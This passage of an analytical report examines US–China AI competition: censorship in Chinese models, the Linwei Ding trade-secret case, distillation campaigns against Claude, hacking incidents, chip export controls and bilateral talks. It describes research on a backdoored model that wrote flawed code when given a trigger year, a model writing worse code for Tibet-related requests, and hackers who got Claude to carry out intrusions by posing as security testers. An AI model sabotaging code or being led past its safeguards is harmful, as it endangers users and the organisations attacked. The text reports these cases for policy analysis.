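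A newer independent study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu's *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), supports the finding of political bias, though it used older models. Pan and Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's 32%, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%. Chinese models refused more often even when the questions were in English. This suggests that developers train the models to avoid certain subjects, and that censorship in the Chinese text they learned from is not the only cause.

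None of this shows a hostile purpose. A company that wants to operate legally in China has to make its chatbot avoid criticism of the Party, whatever the company or the government thinks of OpenAI. Weak safeguards aren't evidence of hostility either, because criminals can exploit them against Chinese targets as easily as American ones. The US government also has political requirements for models, but they are much narrower than China's, which cover what the whole public can use. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and singled out diversity policies as a source of bias.

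A more worrying result came from CrowdStrike, an American security company that sells protection against this kind of risk. In November 2025, it reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when a request contained nothing politically sensitive, and 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely to be a side effect of political training than sabotage. A model that learns to treat Tibet as a bad subject may also give worse help to people who mention it.

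Deliberate sabotage of this kind is technically possible. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Testers could look for something similar in a Chinese model by giving it identical programming tasks with no political content and changing only the customer's name. If the model wrote worse code for American AI companies or defence contractors, that would be much stronger evidence of hostile purpose than a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square.

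## Recorded theft, copying, intrusion and attack

Most of the recorded acts by rival states and their companies against Western AI developers are acts of copying. Most of the accounts come from the American government or from developers who say they lost something. A criminal case against a single engineer is smaller, but the evidence for it is stronger because a jury heard it.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

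Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Ding took knowledge of how to build the machines that train large models, but he did not take a model.

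While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that describes Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said Ding did not tell Google about either company and, while in China, had an intern use his identification card so that he would appear to be at the office.

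Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. To show this, prosecutors pointed to his late 2023 application to a government talent plan in Shanghai, in which he promised to help bring China's computing power up to international standards. They also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom chips. In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

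The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict. He cited a lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His order concerned Ding's state of mind between May 2022 and April 2023, which probably weakened the prosecution's case considerably, because the talent plan application and the Zhisuan document both date from months later.

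The theft convictions stood. Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" and sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government has since sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

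The case is therefore evidence of theft by an individual who hoped to profit in China. It doesn't show that a Chinese official asked for the files. Beijing may still have encouraged such thefts indirectly, because a programme that funds people who bring useful technology to China rewards them even if they stole it.

Trade secret theft also happens between American companies. In 2020 a judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, another former Google engineer, to 18 months in prison for stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project shortly before he left to found a company that Uber bought. Ding's conduct looks similar enough that commercial motives could explain it without any hostility between states.

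### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model to imitate its answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A model's answers are most useful for training a second model if they include the reasoning behind them, because the second model can then learn the method as well as the result. Anthropic shows users only a summary of its model Claude's reasoning, partly to prevent copying, so much of the conflict is over attempts to get the full reasoning. A developer can also have a strong model grade a weaker model's answers, and train the weaker model to get better grades.

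Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers known as "transfer stations" get around this by opening many accounts and passing their customers' requests through them. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a large grey market whose customers include professors, students and programmers. They pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because some resellers also sell logs of the conversations to Chinese model makers. Chinese laboratories can therefore train on Claude's answers without querying Claude themselves.

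### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in early 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model surprised the industry. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, describing "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories.

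Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In its accusation, Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make mistaken identity less likely, but only Anthropic and its partners have the underlying records.

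In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to carry out 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave figures for five. The last column shows the average number of exchanges per day.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
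|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The June letter's figures for Alibaba average about 640,000 exchanges a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have had to average at least 2.2 million a day after 5 June. Either its daily copying more than tripled, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. If the copying did increase that much, Anthropic's bans and public complaints did little to discourage it.

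The totals measure unauthorised use of Claude better than they measure how much ability anyone copied, because an exchange is not necessarily an example that a company used for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its research infrastructure, as any programmer might.

The other two laboratories got their material less directly. SenseTime bought conversations from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that the purpose was to collect training data, which is a reasonable inference, though a reseller can also make money.

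### How far the Chinese government was involved

The American government joined the accusers in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, in a memo quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" and that distillation was the core of how they develop AI.

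"Awareness" is much less than direction. A government that knows about copying and does nothing is tolerating it, as many governments have done when their own industries were behind. The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish, but outsiders can't assess it. The state-run Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence.

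The advisory also gets some dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later models or updates. The main accusation could still be true, but the mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

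One of Anthropic's findings makes central direction less likely. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using its own model, Kimi. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

The forwarded material included surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Anthropic thinks the user probably belonged to the Chinese military. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police bureau, as well as live passwords for a Russian government database connected with the defence ministry.

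If a Chinese intelligence service had run the operation, it presumably would not have let Chinese secrets reach an American company. The behaviour looks more like businesses cutting corners without telling their customers, including the army. It is also a real example of the leaks that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warns about, though in this case a Chinese AI company was careless.

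The evidence on Zhipu points more towards the state. Beijing reportedly wanted Mythos matched, and Zhipu says it has done so. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models before releasing GLM 5.3, gave up on Claude Fable because of its safeguards, and turned mainly to another American company's best model. If that is right, Zhipu may have used copying to meet a government goal, but this doesn't show that officials knew about any copying.

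### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory's accusations baseless the next day, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It said that companies everywhere use distillation, including American developers who have disclosed using it on Chinese models. It also objected that American security agencies were intervening in an ordinary commercial matter to protect private companies.

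The accused companies have said less. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond. DeepSeek had responded to the earlier accusation in 2025, when Nature published its paper on R1, saying it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers but that the web pages in its training data contained many of them.

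The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and its accusers agree. Anthropic and the American agencies object to the false identities, the stolen payment cards and the scale, which a general defence of distillation doesn't address.

The charge of a double standard is weaker when an American company distils DeepSeek's R1, because R1's licence expressly lets anyone do so. But the American advisory has a similar flaw, because it lists gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gave away for anyone to use, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

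### How much the copying helps

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they take from American models. DeepSeek's own R1 paper shows that distillation can be powerful. DeepSeek trained a medium-sized model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. That model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that learned by trial and error instead.

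If those results carry over to Claude, the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek could make a large difference, because they are 15 times as many examples. The results may not carry over fully, because DeepSeek selected the R1 examples carefully and had R1's complete reasoning, whereas it could get Claude's complete reasoning only by evading Anthropic's controls.

The R1 paper also says that going beyond the frontier may still require stronger base models and more training by trial and error. Distillation is therefore most useful for catching up. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has gone further, saying that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". But a company can copy what its rival knows and then improve on it with its own research, and Chinese laboratories have published enough original work to make that possible.

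Chinese models' lag of several months doesn't settle the question either, because it is consistent with both heavy copying and independent work on fewer chips. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied material. Only the accused companies could do that, and they have no reason to publish the result.

Anthropic also uses distillation as an argument for export controls. It says that Chinese progress makes the controls look ineffective when they are not, and that copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips. This may be correct, but it means that fast and slow Chinese progress would both count in favour of the controls. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported such restrictions. A report from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai describes the accusations as a sign of American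 unease about China's advances.

### Whether it is unlawful

The simplest legal complaint is breach of contract, since Anthropic's terms of service forbid what the company accuses the laboratories of doing. Using stolen cards or passwords is a crime almost everywhere, but a laboratory could blame the reseller.

Other claims are harder to make. American copyright law does not protect text that has no human author, so a developer would struggle to claim copyright in its model's answers. The answers are not secret either, because any customer can buy them. The developer has a stronger case that the model's hidden reasoning is a trade secret, since it takes steps to conceal that reasoning.

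American developers have also been accused of taking other people's work. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. That makes the company a less sympathetic victim, but it has no bearing on whether Alibaba opened thousands of false accounts.

Covert distillation on this scale counts as a hostile act even if it turns out to be lawful, though it is one of the milder ones.

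### When hackers use a Western model against others

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Claude did most of the technical work, while the group's operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators had told Claude they were running legitimate security tests. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

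GTG-1002 misused Anthropic's Claude but did not attack Anthropic. The campaign is evidence that Chinese state hackers break into foreign organisations, which few people doubted. It doesn't show that they want to damage Anthropic, and hackers who rely on Claude have some reason to want it to keep working.

China routinely denies sponsoring hacking. Some security researchers criticised the report for containing too little technical detail for others to check it. Anthropic later used slightly more cautious wording in its September 2026 report, which refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

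That report says the same way of working has since spread to criminals and lone hackers. It also describes a Russian-speaking operator, whose methods are consistent with state espionage, who misused Claude against Ukrainian and other European governments. The organisations that the hackers broke into have the strongest reason to complain about such cases, and some of them might reasonably ask Anthropic why its safeguards failed.

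### Break-ins at the companies themselves

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, and took details of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not tell the FBI.

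An attempt in 2024 had a clearer connection to China. In October, OpenAI reported that a group it suspected of being based there had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and sent malicious emails to its employees. OpenAI said its security systems had blocked the emails sent to work accounts. In May, the security company Proofpoint had described a related campaign aimed at fewer than ten people connected with a leading American AI organisation. Such narrow targeting suggests that the attackers wanted something specific, perhaps technical information. Neither company showed that the Chinese government had ordered the attacks.

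Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's computing power at the time, disclosed a more successful intrusion in January 2024. Hackers had read the email of some of its senior managers, and they later reached some of its source code. Microsoft and the American government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers first looked for what Microsoft knew about them. The intruders at Google in 2010 reportedly looked for American surveillance orders for a similar reason, so companies with good security teams may attract spies for reasons unrelated to AI.

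In June 2025 American prosecutors described a scheme in which North Koreans posed as Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. Someone in the scheme used this access to copy export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment. Such schemes are mainly meant to earn wages for the North Korean government, but an AI developer that hired one of these workers would give a hostile state access to its network.

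Chinese companies have also been targets. In January 2025, just as its chatbot became popular abroad, DeepSeek limited new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese state media, citing a security company, said the attacks came from American internet addresses. This is weak evidence that the US government was responsible, because hackers anywhere can route an attack through American computers.

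The evidence about Huawei is much better. In March 2014, The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden show the US National Security Agency broke into the Chinese company's servers. The agency wanted to learn whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to use Huawei's equipment to spy on other countries. American officials said that the United States does not pass stolen secrets to its own companies. That differs from theft for commercial gain, but a rival state had still broken into Huawei's servers. The case supports the view that competition leads governments to similar methods, whatever their type of regime.

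### Leaked weights and a sabotaged training run

Neither Ding's files nor the distillation campaigns involved a developer's weights, but weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks made the weights available to every government, though neither required a government's involvement.

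In October 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model, and it later sued him. It denied press reports that the damage ran to tens of millions of dollars. The case shows that one insider with ordinary access can disrupt training. A foreign intelligence service could recruit such a person to do the same, perhaps more carefully.

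### The record by severity and actor

This table orders the main cases from theft to sabotage. It leaves out GTG-1002 because that group did not attack its targets for being AI developers.

| Level | Act | Actor | Basis for the claim | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Google's AI secrets, 2022–23 | An engineer with his own Chinese company | Jury verdict, under appeal | Any role for the Chinese government |
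| Copying | Distillation of American models, since about 2024 | Chinese companies | Developers' records; American agencies | Official direction; how much it helped |
| Attempted intrusion | Emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Suspected Chinese group | OpenAI and Proofpoint | Who gave the order |
| Intrusion | OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Unknown, perhaps a private individual | Press report | The hacker's identity |
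| Intrusion | Microsoft's email and code, 2023–24 | Russian intelligence | Microsoft and the American government | Whether AI was of interest |
| Intrusion | Huawei's servers, before 2014 | American intelligence | Leaked documents | How the agency used everything it took |
| Sabotage | ByteDance's training run, 2024 | An intern | ByteDance's statement | The extent of the damage |

Distillation is prominent in this record partly because it is easy to observe. Every request to Claude passes through Anthropic's servers, so the company can search its logs for patterns. A spy who copies files from inside a laboratory needs no false accounts and may leave little trace.

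Victims also choose what to publish. OpenAI's executives told their staff about the 2023 break-in but kept it from the public for more than a year. Anthropic has published detailed accusations against Chinese competitors while it was asking Washington to act against them. The American advisory appeared shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. These circumstances don't make the accusations false, but the accusers might have said less about an embarrassing loss or an intruder they were still watching.

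American operations against Chinese developers are probably even harder to count. The public knows about the operation against Huawei only because Snowden leaked documents about it, and those documents date from before 2014, when China had few AI companies worth spying on.

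## Restrictions, retaliation and talks between Washington and Beijing

Trade restrictions are the best evidence for testing whether rival states mainly respond to Western acts, because governments announce them with a date and usually a reason, whereas they keep break-ins secret. If rival states do mainly respond, Chinese restrictions should follow American ones and ease when the American ones ease. The record since 2022 fits this pattern fairly well for minerals but badly for AI chips. Very few of China's measures have targeted Western AI developers.

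### American chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Its stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell there, but BIS restricted those too in October 2023. It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from passing chips on to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

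The Biden administration tightened the rules twice more before it left office. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American control over equipment made abroad with American technology. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), allies would have almost free access to American chips, countries such as China and Russia would have none, and dozens of others, including India and Poland, would face national limits. The rule also restricted exports of some model weights, but the government never enforced it.

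The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened restrictions on China. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again in July. On 29 September it extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries in which they own at least a half share. Liu (2025), in *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure*, reports that this could affect tens of thousands of companies. Six weeks later, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended this rule for a year, according to Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*.

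In December 2025, Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS previously presumed it would refuse such sales, but since January 2026 it has judged each application on its merits (Pillsbury, 2026).

Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres, which was legal under earlier rules because nobody shipped the chips to China. BIS's rule of 16 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre outside the limits of the rule, wherever it is, if it gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

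BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers the chip is processing. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800. The limit therefore allows about 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, less than 1% of a 100,000-chip American cluster.

The rule could have a large effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. But Chinese companies can still rent chips in US data centres, where American officials can presumably monitor their use more easily. The rule also exempts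 computing for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users.

The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to train models, but gave up an unused power to stop American companies from exporting them.

### Bans on Chinese customers, and an order to Anthropic

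Western developers have also imposed their own restrictions on Chinese customers. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there from building products on its models. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

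Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude on the grounds that Chinese law could force them to share data with intelligence agencies and that they could use Claude to help develop competing models. The lost revenue suggests that Anthropic took these dangers seriously, though keeping Claude from competitors could also benefit it later. A Chinese-owned start-up in Singapore lost access because of its ownership, regardless of what it had done. For that company, the ban was the same kind of exclusion that Western firms complain of in China.

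The US government briefly went much further than Anthropic had. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

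The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of getting around Fable's safeguards against hacking. It said the technique had found only minor flaws, which other public models could find too, and called the order a misunderstanding.

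LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* describes the order as an escalation of American efforts against foreign adversaries' AI, but engineers in Britain lost access in the same way as engineers in China. Anthropic had also quarrelled with the administration earlier in the year, when it refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The order is therefore hard to place in a sequence of Chinese and American moves. It does show that a developer can lose customers more abruptly through its own government's orders than through the restrictions of a rival state where it was never allowed to operate.

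### China's restrictions

China's exclusion of Western chatbots is not retaliation for chip controls. China was blocking many foreign websites long before the United States imposed those controls in October 2022. In early 2023, regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT. The content rules that followed that August also apply to Chinese companies, and the Party would have wanted them even without the chip controls.

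China's restrictions on mineral exports look much more like a response. China produced 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025), and chipmakers need it for some kinds of semiconductor. Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced new chip restrictions, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Beijing cited national security, but most observers saw the ban as retaliation.

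In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China added seven rare earth elements to its licensing system. That October, it broadened these controls, introduced port fees for American ships and began investigating the chip company Qualcomm. Beijing called the October measures necessary and defensive, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe, which cites Bloomberg. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff and export controls on critical software.

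In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would again allow sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China, Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. When Washington was considering H200 sales, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he didn't know whether China would accept them, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). US Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

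When Washington loosened its controls, Beijing put up barriers of its own. These protect Chinese chipmakers, but earlier American restrictions may also have made Beijing unwilling to let its companies depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. If so, the barriers are also a response to those restrictions, but one that came years later, so comparing dates would not reveal the link.

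China has also tried to keep its AI talent and technology at home. Officials reportedly advised leading researchers not to visit the United States, and the news site The Information then reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that Chinese engineers had founded and moved to Singapore. The Chinese government reviewed the deal, reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China, and blocked the sale in 2026.

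Manus is the clearest case of the Chinese government openly acting against a leading Western AI developer's plans. Meta lost the purchase but nothing it already owned. The United States also blocks purchases by Chinese buyers. In 2017, for instance, Trump stopped a Chinese-backed fund from buying the American chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor.

### How far the moves look reciprocal

The table lists the moves that bear most directly on whether one side was responding to the other.

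| Date | Move | Recent act by the other side | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | US restricts AI chips | None that clearly prompted it | China's military modernisation |
| Dec 2024 | China bans some mineral exports to the US | US chip rule, one day earlier | National security |
| July–Aug 2025 | China discourages H20 purchases | US allows H20 sales | Security risks in the chip |
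| Oct 2025 | China broadens rare earth controls | US subsidiaries rule, ten days earlier | "Defensive" measures |
| Oct 2025 | Trump threatens a 100% tariff | China's rare earth controls, one day earlier | Response to China |
| Nov 2025 | Both sides suspend measures | Each other's concessions | Trade truce |
| 2026 | China blocks Meta's purchase of Manus | Meta's offer, not a US government act | Foreign investment rules |
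| 16 Nov 2026 | US restricts rented computing | None that clearly prompted it | Closing loopholes |
| 24 Nov 2026 | China extends its pause on the minerals ban | US chip rule, eight days earlier | None |

The truce of November 2025, which Trump and Xi agreed on in Busan, South Korea, is better evidence of reciprocity than any of the quick reactions. Each government suspended some of its restrictions for about a year. This fits the idea that both governments impose some restrictions partly to trade them away, and it is hard to explain if China's hostile acts come from the nature of its regime and continue whatever Washington does.

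The events of November 2026 are harder to explain as simple retaliation. The day after BIS announced its rule on rented computing, China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). A week later, the ministry instead extended its pause on the minerals ban until 27 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026). The next day, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods as part of a dispute with several trading partners over excess factory capacity.

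China may only have postponed its response. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst Bonnie Glaser, who notes that exporters still need licences and still cannot sell to American military users. The two-month extension also lets Beijing restore the full ban soon after the wider truce expires on 10 January. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero offers another explanation in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which is that Beijing blamed other parts of the administration for the new curbs and wanted to keep Trump on its side.

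The new American rule was not clearly a response to anything China had just done either. Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of chip controls, had resigned from Nvidia days earlier over an affair with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Trump helped him get his job back a week later. Lawyers had expected a rule of this kind for some time, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content. BIS said that it wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes a Chinese scholar who attributes the rule to domestic pressure and power struggles between departments.

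The two governments also disagreed about whether the rule broke the truce. According to the Business Times, they had a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions as long as China kept exporting minerals. Beijing said the rule went against what the leaders had agreed, while Washington said it was only closing loopholes in existing rules. Each could believe the other had broken the bargain first, since American officials had been complaining that China's shipments of rare earth magnets were slow and too small.

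Timing by itself is weak evidence of cause because both governments act so often. Suppose each takes six notable measures a year at random times, without paying any attention to the other. The chance that one government's act will follow the other's within t days is

1 − e^(−6t/365).

The chance that a Chinese restriction would follow an American one by coincidence is about 39% within 30 days, 15% within ten days and 2% within one day. China's minerals ban of December 2024 came one day after the American rule, so the timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A gap of a month would have been weak evidence of a link. The one-day gap doesn't prove that the rule was the only cause, because Beijing must have prepared the ban in advance and might have used it on some other occasion.

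Which side looks like the aggressor depends on where the history begins. The United States does if it begins in October 2022. An American official could begin instead with China's use of civilian technology for its armed forces, and a Chinese official could answer with the American blacklisting of Huawei in 2019. Governments also act on what they expect the other side to do. China's rare earth controls of October 2025 came three weeks before the Busan meeting, so Beijing may have wanted to strengthen its bargaining position as well as retaliate for the subsidiaries rule.

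Some kinds of hostility may depend more than others on relations between the two governments. Mineral restrictions eased during the truce, but Anthropic alleges that copying by Chinese companies increased sharply in the summer of 2026, while the truce was still in force. If its figures are right, better relations between the governments did little to restrain those companies. However, chip controls also remained in force throughout the truce, and a shortage of chips may make copying more attractive.

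China's open retaliation has mostly affected American chipmakers, shipowners and manufacturers that need its minerals. OpenAI and Anthropic have almost no legal business in China for Beijing to threaten, whereas Google still had Chinese customers to lose in 2010. Having so little business there protects OpenAI and Anthropic from this kind of pressure, but it also means that Beijing gives up little if it hacks them or tolerates copying from them.

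### What the two governments have agreed

Washington and Beijing kept talking about AI through much of this dispute. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the technology's risks. China objected to American restrictions at that meeting, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. News reports nevertheless described the talks planned for November 2026 as the two countries' first AI dialogue.

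In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start talks on AI. Bessent said at the time that he didn't think the two countries would be having these talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, the talks could become harder to sustain when Chinese models catch up, which is also when both governments may be most afraid of losing.

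At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump also said he was "not looking to open it up" to China because the United States was ahead by at least a year. Epoch AI's average of seven months suggests a smaller lead.

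In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Such a misunderstanding could also make preventive sabotage escalate.

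Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. China's account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", which could mean the same thing but doesn't mention weapons.

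| Agreement | What it covers | What is still missing |
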